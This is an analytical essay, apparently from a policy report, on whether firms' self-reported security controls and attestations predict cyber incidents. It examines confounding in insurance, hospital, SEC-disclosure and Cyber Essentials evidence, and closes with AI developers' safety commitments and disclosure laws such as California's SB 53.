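Gallagher Re's ratios of 3.17 and 6.93 can't be compared with Marsh McLennan's 5.58 to judge whether questionnaires work better, because the two sources compare different kinds of groups. Gallagher Re ranks firms on many measurements and compares the two ends of the ranking, leaving out the 60% of firms in the middle. Marsh McLennan compares all the firms that answered no to a single question with all those that answered yes, however small either group is.

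The questionnaire and scan results become more comparable if an insurer ranks firms by their answer to one question and compares the worst fifth with the best. Only 4% of firms said no to the hardening question, so the worst fifth would also include 16% of firms that said yes. Its average incident rate would be about 15.6%, compared with 8.1% in the best fifth, a ratio of only 1.9 despite the question's signal strength of 5.58. For the question about administrator rights, more than a fifth of firms gave each answer, so the ratio stays at 2.92, which is higher than for the hardening question and close to the 3.17 that Gallagher Re got from scans.

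The comparison is still uneven, because the studies cover different firms, years and kinds of incident. The questions in the table are also among the ten that did best out of a much longer list, whereas Gallagher Re tested its model's predictions of insurers' losses on data the model hadn't seen. But the calculation uses only one answer at a time, and an insurer could combine dozens. Multiplying the signal strengths together would exaggerate the result, though, because a firm that has one control usually has others.

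An insurer needs to know how much better it could predict claims with the questionnaire than without it. To find out, it could build a model from each firm's size, industry and scan results, add the questionnaire answers, and check whether predictions improved for firms not used to build the model. Gallagher Re's models don't include questionnaire answers, and Marsh McLennan's 2023 study doesn't include scan results. Of the seven insurance and scanning studies that Seymour and Woods list, only one, by the insurer At-Bay, used both. The results they cite from it compare claim rates among firms with different email systems, which doesn't show how much the questionnaire answers improved predictions.

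Insurers already hold the data for such a test, but none appears to have published one as of December 2026. Pain and Romanosky found in March 2026 that most insurers still struggled to assess cyber risk accurately, partly because they could see little of what happened inside their clients' networks. They also found that some clients avoid their insurers' security services because they fear that what they share will affect their future prices and cover. Those clients have the same reason to be careful about what they admit on a questionnaire.

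## Why firms reporting more safeguards can show more incidents

Marsh McLennan's clients that reported more safeguards mostly had fewer claims, but the opposite is true in other data. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) analyses a government survey of Israeli firms. Its figures imply that about 57% of the firms with six basic safeguards, including a strong password policy, had dealt with a cyberattack in the past year, compared with about 40% of the other firms.

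Firms that report more safeguards against hacking can also report more attacks, though the safeguards presumably don't attract hackers. This can happen because firms add safeguards after an attack, because the firms that criminals most want to attack also have the most safeguards, or because well-monitored firms notice more attacks. All three can occur in the same data, and each needs a different remedy.

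### Buying protection after an attack

If incidents lead firms to adopt controls, the two will be correlated through reverse causation, even though the controls came too late to affect those incidents.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) measured which security products firms adopt after an attack. The study took 102 American organisations that had publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020, and matched each with a firm of similar size in the same narrow industry that had no such attack on record. A commercial database listed the security products each firm used in 2018 and 2022.

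| Average per firm | Attacked firms, 2018 | Other firms, 2018 | Attacked firms, 2022 | Other firms, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security products | 2.43 | 2.46 | 6.51 | 5.11 |
| Types of product (out of 12) | 1.87 | 2.01 | 4.31 | 3.59 |
| Core types of product (out of 4) | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 1.37 |

The attacked firms and the others were almost the same before the attacks. Both groups then bought more products, but the attacked firms added about 0.9 more types of product than the others, a statistically significant difference. The difference in the total number of products was not significant. An analyst with only the 2022 data would find that firms with broader protection were more likely to have suffered an attack.

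The 2018 figures also suggest that a list of a firm's products is little help in predicting attacks, since firms that were about to be attacked had roughly as many products as the rest. But with only 204 firms, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a product type, and owning a product doesn't mean using it well.

Gandal and colleagues cite two studies of American hospitals that show that the timing of security investments matters. In one, hospitals that invested more were more likely to have had a breach. The other separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested beforehand had fewer breaches later.

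An insurer can avoid the crudest version of this problem by comparing a firm's answers only with incidents that happen after it gives them. But the answers may still be related to earlier attacks. A firm that bought protection because of an attack two years ago may continue to have whatever attracted the criminals.

Comparing the same firm before and after it adopts a control can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose firms tend to adopt a control after an unusually bad year. The next year will probably be better even if the control does nothing, so the control will look effective.

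### Attractive targets

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives financial firms as an example of organisations that have the best controls but still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them more. This difference in exposure confounds comparisons between firms because it affects both controls and incidents, creating a correlation between them that doesn't depend on whether the controls work.

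In the hypothetical population below, a control halves the risk of every firm that has it. Large firms are ten times as risky as small ones, and most large firms have the control.

| | Firms with the control | Incidents a year | Rate | Firms without it | Incidents a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 200 | 2 | 1% | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Large firms | 160 | 16 | 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
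| All firms | 360 | 18 | 5.0% | 640 | 20 | 3.1% |

Firms with the control have 1.6 times the incident rate of firms without it, even though the control halves the risk for both small and large firms. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because large firms have higher incident rates and make up 44% of the firms with the control but only 6% of those without it.

An analyst who knows each firm's size can fix the problem by comparing firms of the same size. If both groups had the same mix of firms as the whole population, 80% small and 20% large, the rate would be 2.8% with the control and 5.6% without it. Size is easy to find out, but how much criminals want what a firm has is much harder to measure, and an analyst can't adjust for it without data.

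### Noticing more attacks

Firms can only report the incidents they know about, so an effective set of controls can look harmful if it also improves detection. This is called detection bias. Suppose a set of controls, including good monitoring, halves a firm's yearly chance of an intrusion from 20% to 10%. If firms with the controls notice 90% of intrusions and firms without them notice 30%, then 9% of firms with the controls will report an intrusion, compared with 6% of firms without them.

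The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* covers only the breaches and attacks that organisations could identify and were willing to report. In it, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of the smallest, according to *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary by the advice service NI Business Info. Large businesses surely have more attacks, but they are also more likely to employ someone who would notice one, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

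Detection bias is probably smaller in insurance claims. A firm hit by ransomware can hardly miss it, because the criminals demand money. But a firm that never discovers a data theft won't file a claim for it. Detection bias may be a bigger problem for AI, because organisations report AI incidents unevenly.

### Separating security from exposure

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, put these problems into a single causal model. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, describes it as having two stages, in which threats lead to a successful compromise and the compromise leads to harm. The outcome of each stage depends on how exposed and how secure the victim is. Researchers can't observe a firm's security directly, so they estimate it from indicators, such as which controls the firm has adopted or which of its systems anyone can reach from the internet.

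In this model, a questionnaire answer is an indirect indicator of security. Woods and Böhme find that comparisons that leave out threat and exposure can link more security spending or more software updates to higher rates of compromise. In studies that account for both, indicators of security help explain who gets compromised, especially if the study combines several of them.

Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, studied 1,259 web hosting companies that keep many customers' websites on shared servers. They scanned 442,684 of the sites for 15 indicators, such as whether the software was up to date. They then counted how many of each company's sites appeared on lists of phishing or malware sites in the second half of 2016.

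Company size, measured by the number of sites and internet addresses, explained 71% of the variation in both malware and phishing counts. Adding the security indicators raised this to 74% for malware and 76% for phishing. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that the indicators explained "only" another 3%, which is right for malware but too low for phishing.

Even 5% is a small share of the variation, mostly because the companies differ so much in size. The median company hosted about 10,000 sites and the largest about 33 million, so almost any factor other than size would explain little by comparison. Such a factor can still have a large effect on each company. Among companies of the same size, the model predicts that the best tenth for "web application security" would have less than a quarter as much phishing as the worst tenth.

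Exposure may partly explain the fourfold difference. Sites scored 0 for outdated software, 1 for up-to-date software and 2 for not running that kind of software. A company whose customers mostly had very simple sites would therefore score well without effort, and its sites would also give attackers less to exploit. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators may partly reflect how complex and exposed the sites are.

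They also found that the relationship between a single indicator and incidents can reverse depending on what else is in the model. At first, companies with more sites running outdated content management systems (programs for editing a website, such as WordPress) had more phishing. After the researchers controlled for the number of sites running any version of such a program, having more outdated ones was associated with less phishing. The programs themselves seem to attract attacks, and the number of outdated copies had been a proxy for the total number of copies. The reversal doesn't show that old software is safer. Because of such reversals, the researchers combined the 15 indicators into four broader scores instead of relying on any one of them.

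Another way to deal with exposure is to compare each firm with itself over time. Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman (2017), in *The Effects of Security Management on Security Events*, did this for 480 of the 500 largest American companies, using 294 days of data from a security monitoring company. They counted open ports, which are points where a computer accepts outside connections, and looked for signs of trouble such as contact with networks of hijacked computers.

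When Nagle and colleagues compared companies with each other, doubling the number of open ports was associated with about 55% higher odds of trouble on a given day. When they also allowed for lasting differences between companies, such as size and industry, the figure fell to about 19%, so those differences explained much of the original link but not all of it. Part of the remaining link could still come from how the data were collected, because the same monitoring company measured both the ports and the trouble, and it might have found more of both on days when it could see more of a firm's network.

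Both studies took their indicators from outside scans instead of attestations, so they avoid the problem of false answers. An analyst working with questionnaires would have to deal with both exposure and false answers.

### The Israeli survey

Gandal and colleagues used self-reported data on controls and incidents from an unusually good sample. Israel's statistics bureau surveyed 2,500 private businesses in 2020 and 2021 for the National Cyber Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency. The businesses had more than 10 employees and were outside finance, health, education and agriculture. They were legally required to answer, and 2,020 (81%) did.

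The survey asked about 20 security measures, and the average firm among the 993 analysed had 15. Gandal and colleagues picked out six that are fairly easy to adopt: a strong password policy, prompt software updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and using only software its maker still supports. Of the firms analysed, 37% had all six.

After Gandal and colleagues adjusted for revenue, number of employees, industry and use of online services, firms with all six measures were still 9.5 percentage points more likely to have handled an attack. The unadjusted gap is about 17 points, so measured differences in exposure account for a little under half of it. The rest could come from unmeasured exposure, from firms adding controls after an attack, or from better detection.

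To get around this problem, the study used an instrumental variable, which changes how many controls a firm has but doesn't affect its incidents in any other way. Ideally, chance alone would determine this variable. Suppose a government wrote to half of all firms, chosen at random, and urged them to adopt the six measures. As a result, 15 more firms in every hundred adopted them, and the firms that got the letter had 6 fewer incidents per hundred than those that didn't. The letter could reduce incidents only by getting firms to adopt the measures, so the whole reduction must come from those 15 firms. On average, adopting the measures cut those firms' chance of an incident by 6 ÷ 15, or 40 percentage points. Past attacks can't distort this result, because they didn't affect who got the letter.

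Israel held no lottery. Instead, the study used firms' answers about a guidance document that the Directorate had published in June 2017, at least a year and a half before the period in which the survey counted attacks. Only firms that knew about the guidance could say whether they had followed it, which is why the analysis covers 993 firms and not all 2,020. Of these, 384 said they had implemented it fully. After adjustment, they were 15.4 points more likely than the others to have all six measures, and the published estimates imply that they were about 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack:

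effect of having all six measures = −5.8 ÷ 15.4 = −0.38

So the sign reverses, and having all six measures now reduces the chance of an incident by 38 percentage points. The riskiest firms, according to Gandal and colleagues, are large, have high revenue, use cloud services and sell online. Their estimated chance of an incident falls from 80% to 42%. Woods and Seymour quote both figures, which are a model's predictions for this type of firm, not the share of firms that reported attacks.

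The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5. The model also assumes that the measures take the same 38 points off every firm's risk, which can't be right. A small firm with none of the study's risk factors would go from an estimated 26% chance of an incident without the measures to minus 12% with them. In a second model from the study that rules out impossible values, using 18 of the 20 measures instead of 13 lowers a high-risk firm's chance of an incident from 76% to 58%, which seems more believable.

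### Is the instrument any good?

Even the direction of the result is believable only if the instrument is valid. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation of the guidance as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and they argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the security measures. That is hard to accept when estimating the effect of the six basic measures. Firms with all six had 18 of the 20 measures on average, while other firms had 13, so the estimate for the six includes whatever effect the additional measures had. A vigilant firm probably also runs its controls better, which a yes-or-no question doesn't capture. If half of the 5.8-point difference came from anything other than the six measures, their effect would be 19 points instead of 38.

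Among firms in the study that had all six measures, 47% of those that had fully implemented the guidance had handled an attack, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. Gandal and colleagues think timing explains the gap, presumably because more firms in the second group added the measures after an attack. But the same gap would appear if vigilance protected firms in ways that the six measures don't cover.

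The data are also self-reported. A survey commissioned by the Directorate asked firms whether they had followed the Directorate's own advice. A firm that wanted to look good could say that it had, tick every security measure and leave out an attack. Before any adjustment, 42% of the firms that claimed full implementation reported an attack, compared with 49% of the rest. Gandal and colleagues point out that only 39% of firms claimed full implementation, when nearly all of them could have. That is a fair sign that most firms were honest, but if just 27 of the 384 firms that claimed full implementation had hidden an attack, that would explain the whole difference.

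If some firms implemented the guidance because they had been attacked, the measures would look less effective than they are. Gandal and colleagues therefore conclude that their estimate probably understates the effect, but that follows only if this error is larger than the ones that exaggerate it.

The outcome measure is also a problem, because firms reported whether they had to "handle" any attacks in the previous 12 months, including unsuccessful attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms that said yes reported any harm. A password policy can't stop criminals from trying, although it may stop an attempt before anyone has to deal with it. Malware detection, one of the six measures, could lead a firm to notice and handle more attacks. The study therefore provides little evidence about serious breaches, which insurers and regulators care about most.

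The study is good evidence that the unadjusted correlation between controls and incidents can have the wrong sign, but weaker evidence of how much the controls help.

### What an insurer can use and a regulator can't

Suppose an insurer is forecasting claims in the hypothetical population of small and large firms, and knows only whether each firm has the control. It should expect a higher claim rate from firms with the control (5.0%) than from firms without it (3.1%). That forecast will be right on average, even though the control reduces risk. Asking about firm size as well would improve it.

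A regulator looking at the same two numbers might wrongly conclude that the control was useless or even harmful. Making it compulsory would cut incidents from 38 a year to 28, assuming that firms forced to adopt it benefit as much as those that chose to. Confounding can also make a control look more effective than it is, as it may have done in Marsh McLennan's results.

Regulators rarely have evidence from random assignment. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews 18 studies, none of them a randomised trial, and argues that correlations are still a reliable guide if they recur across studies and there is a good technical reason to expect them. That is sensible for practices like fixing known software flaws, where the mechanism is obvious, but less helpful for practices like writing a policy document, where the link with incidents could easily come from the kind of firm that writes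 one. Governments could get better evidence by offering randomly chosen firms free help with a security control and comparing their later incidents with those of other firms.

Insurers also can't rely on a confounded correlation indefinitely, because it depends on which firms happen to have the control. Suppose all the small firms in the example adopt it and the large ones change nothing. Firms with the control would then have an incident rate of 2.5%, and firms without it a rate of 20%. The control would now be associated with fewer incidents instead of more, even though its effect hadn't changed. An insurer still using last year's figures would charge the wrong firms more. And an insurer that offers a discount to persuade firms to adopt a control needs to know whether the control prevents incidents, just as a regulator does.

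## What happens when attestation is paid for or required

The link between a control and incidents can change when different firms adopt the control, or when firms get a new reason to claim that they have it. From 2011 the US government paid hospitals to attest that they were making proper use of electronic records, which included checking for security risks. In the same year, staff at the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), advised listed companies that they might have to disclose cybersecurity risks. Since 2014 the UK government has backed a security certificate that organisations can get by assessing themselves or by letting someone else test their systems.

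### Paying hospitals to attest

In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered up to $27 billion to promote electronic medical records. To get the money, a hospital had to attest to "meaningful use" of a certified record system. Among other things, it had to say that it had conducted or reviewed a security risk analysis (an assessment of how patients' data might leak) and had corrected weaknesses it found.

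Many of these hospitals would have adopted electronic medical records anyway. Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, but Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, estimate that it would have reached 67% without the payments. Still, the payments gave every hospital with a suitable system a reason to attest, regardless of how good its security was.

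The security part of the attestation required less than it might seem to. Certified systems had to include security functions such as access control and automatic log-off, but hospitals did not have to use most of them, as the lawyer Adam Greene pointed out in *Meaningful Use Crosswalk to the Security Rule* (2012). Official guidance also let providers attest before they had fully addressed every risk. A federal appeals court cited that guidance when it upheld the dismissal of a fraud suit against Kettering, an Ohio hospital network, and added that a breach did not by itself make an attestation false.

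Some hospitals may not have done even the risk analysis properly. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* cites a federal audit from 2016 to 2017 in which 86% of healthcare organisations had not done an in-depth risk analysis. The audit wasn't limited to hospitals that had attested, and some hospitals could have done an analysis that the auditors found too shallow. But most hospitals had attested by then, so such a high failure rate suggests that many of them overstated what they had done.

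Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, tested whether hospitals had fewer breaches after attesting. To allow for differences in exposure, they combined two techniques. Propensity score matching estimates each hospital's probability of attesting from its known characteristics, then compares attesters with non-attesters that had a similar probability. Difference-in-differences compares how much the two groups changed:

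effect = (attesters' rate after − attesters' rate before) − (others' rate after − others' rate before)

Suppose the attesters' yearly breach rate rises from 4% to 5% while the other hospitals' rate rises from 3% to 6%. The estimated effect of attestation is 1 − 3, or −2 percentage points, even though the attesters' rate rose. The method removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, including differences that nobody measured. It assumes that without attestation both groups' breach rates would have changed by the same amount. If hospitals tended to attest just after hiring a better head of IT, the estimate would wrongly include that person's effect on breaches.

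Hospitals that attested to Stage 1 of the programme had fewer external breaches in the short term but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by insiders, such as an employee losing a memory stick, increased at first but fell in the long term. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

This pattern is some evidence that hospitals made real changes when they attested, because paperwork alone would be unlikely to move accidental and external breaches in opposite directions. Accidents may have risen early on because staff were learning new systems, or because hospitals noticed more of them once they started looking for risks. The result for malicious insiders is weak evidence either way because such breaches are rare. Another dataset, covering thousands of American hospitals, has only 22 to 30 malicious breaches of any kind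 a year from 2010 to 2012. If half of all hospitals attested and attesting prevented a third of their malicious breaches, they would have about 10 a year, compared with 15 at the other hospitals, and chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

The method removes lasting differences between hospitals, so the results are evidence about whether attesting changed a hospital's risk, but not about whether hospitals that attested were safer than others.

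### Digital records and symbolic compliance

The payments also encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic records, which can increase the risk of a data breach. Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?*, found that implementing electronic records made a breach about 3.1 times as likely, mostly because of accidents. Pursuing meaningful use raised the risk of an accidental breach by a further factor of about 1.8, but had no significant effect on the overall number of breaches. Both effects were stronger at larger hospitals.

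Those estimates are compatible with Kwon and Johnson's, though they seem less favourable to the programme. Kim and Kwon looked at hospitals that had started working towards meaningful use, and only 30% of these had attested by 2012, when the data end. The data would therefore include the early rise in accidents but exclude most of any later fall.

Kim and Kwon's estimates are also fairly unstable. The estimated risk of any kind of breach from pursuing meaningful use ranged from 1.2 to 2.1 times the normal level, depending on which instrumental variables they used. A federal rule requiring hospitals to report large breaches also took effect during the study period, in September 2009, and the number of breaches in the data jumped from 38 that year to 96 in 2010.

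Averages like these may hide differences between hospitals that changed how they worked and hospitals that only wanted to look compliant. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) call these substantive and symbolic adopters, and argue that outside pressures and a hospital's own characteristics determine which it becomes. They found that security investments did less to prevent breaches at symbolic adopters. Kwon and Johnson's earlier study, *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, found that investing before a breach helped less when the hospital was under outside pressure to invest.

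Other work by the same pair suggests the opposite. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance significantly improved security at hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference at mature ones. The immature hospitals were also more likely to be motivated by compliance, so they sound like symbolic adopters, yet they gained the most. A hospital with very little security may benefit from working through even a basic checklist, whatever its motive. But the study measured compliance by the hospitals' own perception, and hospitals that rate their compliance highly may also be slow to notice breaches.

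### Advising companies to disclose their risks

Listed companies admit to cybersecurity dangers in the "risk factors" section of their annual reports, whereas most attestations are claims of safety. If companies disclose honestly and selectively, those that mention cybersecurity should have more incidents later.

At least some of the unchecked statements about safeguards in these disclosures helped predict breaches. In *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) built a decision tree, a model that sorts cases using a series of simple questions. It used the wording of companies' security risk factors to classify which companies would later have a breach reported in the media. Companies that discussed how they were reducing the risk were less likely to have one, although they may simply have been better run.

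On 13 October 2011 the SEC's staff published guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks and incidents. It created no new duty, but the staff thought companies' existing duties might require such disclosure, according to Alston & Bird's *Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2018). Companies could mention a remote risk with little risk to themselves, and keeping quiet now seemed to leave them more exposed to a lawsuit if they had a breach. Many added cybersecurity disclosures after the guidance, often as risk factors, according to a passage quoted by Stark (2018).

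Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, compared the periods before and after the SEC issued its guidance. Before the guidance, companies that disclosed a cybersecurity risk were more likely to report an incident later. Afterwards, the association was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest the guidance may have encouraged companies to disclose cybersecurity risks regardless of their size.

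The hypothetical figures below show how that could happen. Of 1,000 companies, 300 have a 10% yearly chance of an incident and 700 have a 2% chance, and no company's security changes.

| | High-risk companies disclosing | Low-risk companies disclosing | Incident rate, disclosers | Incident rate, others | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before guidance | 60% | 20% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 1.9 |
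| After guidance | 95% | 90% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 1.3 |

Before the guidance, high-risk companies are three times as likely as low-risk ones to disclose. Afterwards they are only about 1.06 times as likely, so a disclosure is almost no help in identifying high-risk companies. Insurance answers become less useful for the same reason when nearly every firm says yes.

The number of silent companies also falls from 680 to 85, and those 85 have about three incidents a year in total. Even if silence were still fairly informative, an analyst would struggle to detect it with so few incidents. The loss of significance that Li and colleagues found could therefore mean that disclosure had become less informative, that too few silent companies were left for comparison, or both. The companies' incentives make the first explanation likely, but the statistical result alone doesn't establish it.

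Disclosures still had some predictive value. Li and colleagues found that the length of a company's cybersecurity risk factors was related to later incidents. In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020) used the text of companies' disclosures to build a measure that predicted future attacks. These findings conflict with the post-2011 result only if one treats disclosure as a yes or a no. Even when almost every company mentions cybersecurity, companies can differ in how much they say and how they say it.

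Some of that predictive power probably comes from exposure. Florackis and colleagues' measure was higher in industries that rely more on information technology, and it correlated with several characteristics of companies that get attacked.

Since December 2023, American listed companies have also had to describe how they manage and oversee cybersecurity risk. These descriptions are closer to safety attestations because they cover what the company does to protect itself. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* analysed 3,440 of them from 2024 and found that their length, repetitiveness and specificity depended mainly on factors such as company size, financial performance, auditor quality and what similar companies wrote. Whether the company had suffered a cyber incident in the past made no difference. This is discouraging, since past incidents are one of the few clues to security that outsiders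 can check. But testing whether the descriptions predict incidents would require comparing those from 2024 with incidents in later years, and examining which practices the companies described as well as the style of the text.

### Britain's two levels of certificate

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme comes closest to a direct test of the effect of checking, because it certifies the same five groups of technical controls with and without a technical inspection. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) describes the basic level as "verified self-assessment". Someone reviews the applicant's answers but doesn't test its systems. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of a sample of those systems.

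In her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that "recent insurance data" showed organisations with Cyber Essentials to be 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) traces an earlier figure of 80% to the 2023 annual review of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, which compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy.

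If the 92% figure is right, uncertified organisations make claims about 12.5 times as often as certified ones. Marsh McLennan's strongest question had a relative risk of only 5.58, and that was probably inflated by luck. Even if the Cyber Essentials controls halve an organisation's risk, other differences between certified and uncertified organisations would have to explain a further gap of about sixfold in claim rates.

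Selection could explain much of that. According to The Record, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible. Organisations that join such a small scheme are likely to be unusual. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. The holders rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. The evaluation attributes this to greater awareness of risk among users, but worried organisations may also have been more likely to join. Most holders thought they would probably have adopted the controls even without the certificate, and Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that holders may have been more inclined towards security in the first place.

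Comparing organisations with the same policy ensures they could claim for the same kinds of loss. It doesn't adjust for their size, industry or earlier claims, and the government quotes its figure without any such adjustment. The comparison also doesn't show how the organisations got the policy. CyberSmart notes that many certification providers include insurance with the certificate, often free. If the certified group got its cover that way and the comparison group bought it, adverse selection could make the buyers riskier, because some would have bought cover after a scare. Organisations with free cover might also forget they had it and never claim.

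A small number of claims would also make these percentages imprecise. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certified organisations and would normally expect ten claims a year from them. Two claims would be 80% fewer than expected and one would be 90% fewer, so the apparent improvement from 80% to 92% could be due to a single claim. A much larger group would make the figure more precise but wouldn't remove the selection effect.

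There is better evidence that the controls work when organisations use them. The evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. But the study tested the controls, not whether certified organisations had them. Being certified is easy to confuse with having the controls. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page now attributes the 92% reduction to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", whereas Clark's speech was about organisations with Cyber Essentials. At the basic level, nobody has tested whether the controls are in place, and plenty of uncertified organisations may have them.

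The government also doesn't break down its 92% figure by level. If Plus holders had far fewer claims than basic holders, that would suggest inspection adds information, while similar rates would suggest the form is nearly as good as the test. Neither result would be conclusive, because organisations choose their level. A defence supplier might get Plus because a customer demands it, and might also attract more capable attackers.

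### Fewer incidents, less information

Paying for attestation or requiring it can reduce incidents while making attestations worse at predicting them. Suppose 200 careful hospitals each have a 2% yearly chance of a breach, 800 others each have a 4% chance, and only the careful ones attest. Attesters have half the breach rate of the rest. Now suppose the government starts paying for attestation, so the other 800 do a risk analysis, cut their rate to 3% and attest as well. Expected breaches fall from 36 a year to 28, which may well justify the money. But every hospital now attests, so attesting no longer distinguishes careful hospitals from the rest.

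Kwon and Johnson found that breaches changed after hospitals attested, while Li and colleagues found that a disclosure had stopped distinguishing risky listed companies from safe ones. These results are compatible because an attestation programme can change behaviour even if the attestations don't show which organisations are risky. A regulator could reasonably want a programme that improves behaviour, provided the regulator doesn't use the attestations to decide whom to inspect.

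Studies conflict on whether pressure improves behaviour. Compliance helped the least mature of the 243 hospitals, but outside pressure made early investment less effective, and security spending achieved less at symbolic adopters. The studies are all observational and use different measures of pressure and compliance, so it isn't clear which result would hold in another industry. The hospital programme both paid for new record systems, which created new ways to lose data, and asked hospitals to look for security risks. Paying for the risk analysis alone might have had a different effect.

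None of the three programmes has cleanly tested whether checking an attestation makes it more informative. Cyber Essentials could do so by choosing some basic-level applicants at random, testing their systems as if they had applied for Plus, and comparing their later insurance claims with those of the other basic-level applicants. The tests would show how often the self-assessments were wrong, and the claims would show whether organisations that gave wrong answers had more incidents and whether testing prevented incidents. If testing halved a claim rate of 1% a year, a trial would need about 9,300 insured organisations, half of them tested, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. That is less than a third of the number that held certificates in 2024.

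## What AI companies attest to and how much of it can be confirmed

AI developers publish their safety commitments, and sometimes evidence that they kept them, but outsiders rarely see what the companies did. AI has no widely used equivalent of the independent tests in Cyber Essentials Plus, so most public information about developers' safety practices comes from the developers themselves.

### What companies must state, and to whom

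The table lists the main statements that apply to developers of the most capable models. The first two are voluntary promises and the rest have some legal force.

| Statement | What the company states | Who checks | Incident reports | Specific penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | That it will keep eight promises on safety, security and openness | Nobody | None | None |
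| Seoul commitments (2024) | That it will publish and follow a safety framework | Nobody | None | None |
| EU code of practice (2025) | How it assesses and limits systemic risks | The EU's AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | How it manages catastrophic risks, and what it found before each release | The attorney general can sue, but nobody has to inspect | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
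| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Much the same as in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Apple signed in 2024. The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept the commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues.

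At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Twelve had done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but six others that had made the promise, including the French developer Mistral, had not.

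The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they give the AI Office a safety framework and report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office can also demand documents and test models itself. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining these developers in August 2026. It can fine them for negligent as well as deliberate breaches, and for misleading answers to its requests, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to check its facts.

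### California's law in detail

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has the longest record of the American laws, at less than a year. Its full set of duties applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators.

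The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject but sets no minimum standard. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one promises far more than the other, and a company with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments to violate.

With each new model, developers must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the results, along with the role of any outside evaluators. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

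The law prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This test is stricter than the "knowledge and belief" standard on the Travelers insurance form, because a court might find it unreasonable for a developer to make a claim it never checked. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that misreads its own framework in good faith can still be fined for failing to follow it.

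An earlier draft was stricter. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. They also removed the duty to publish risk assessments of internal-use models and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

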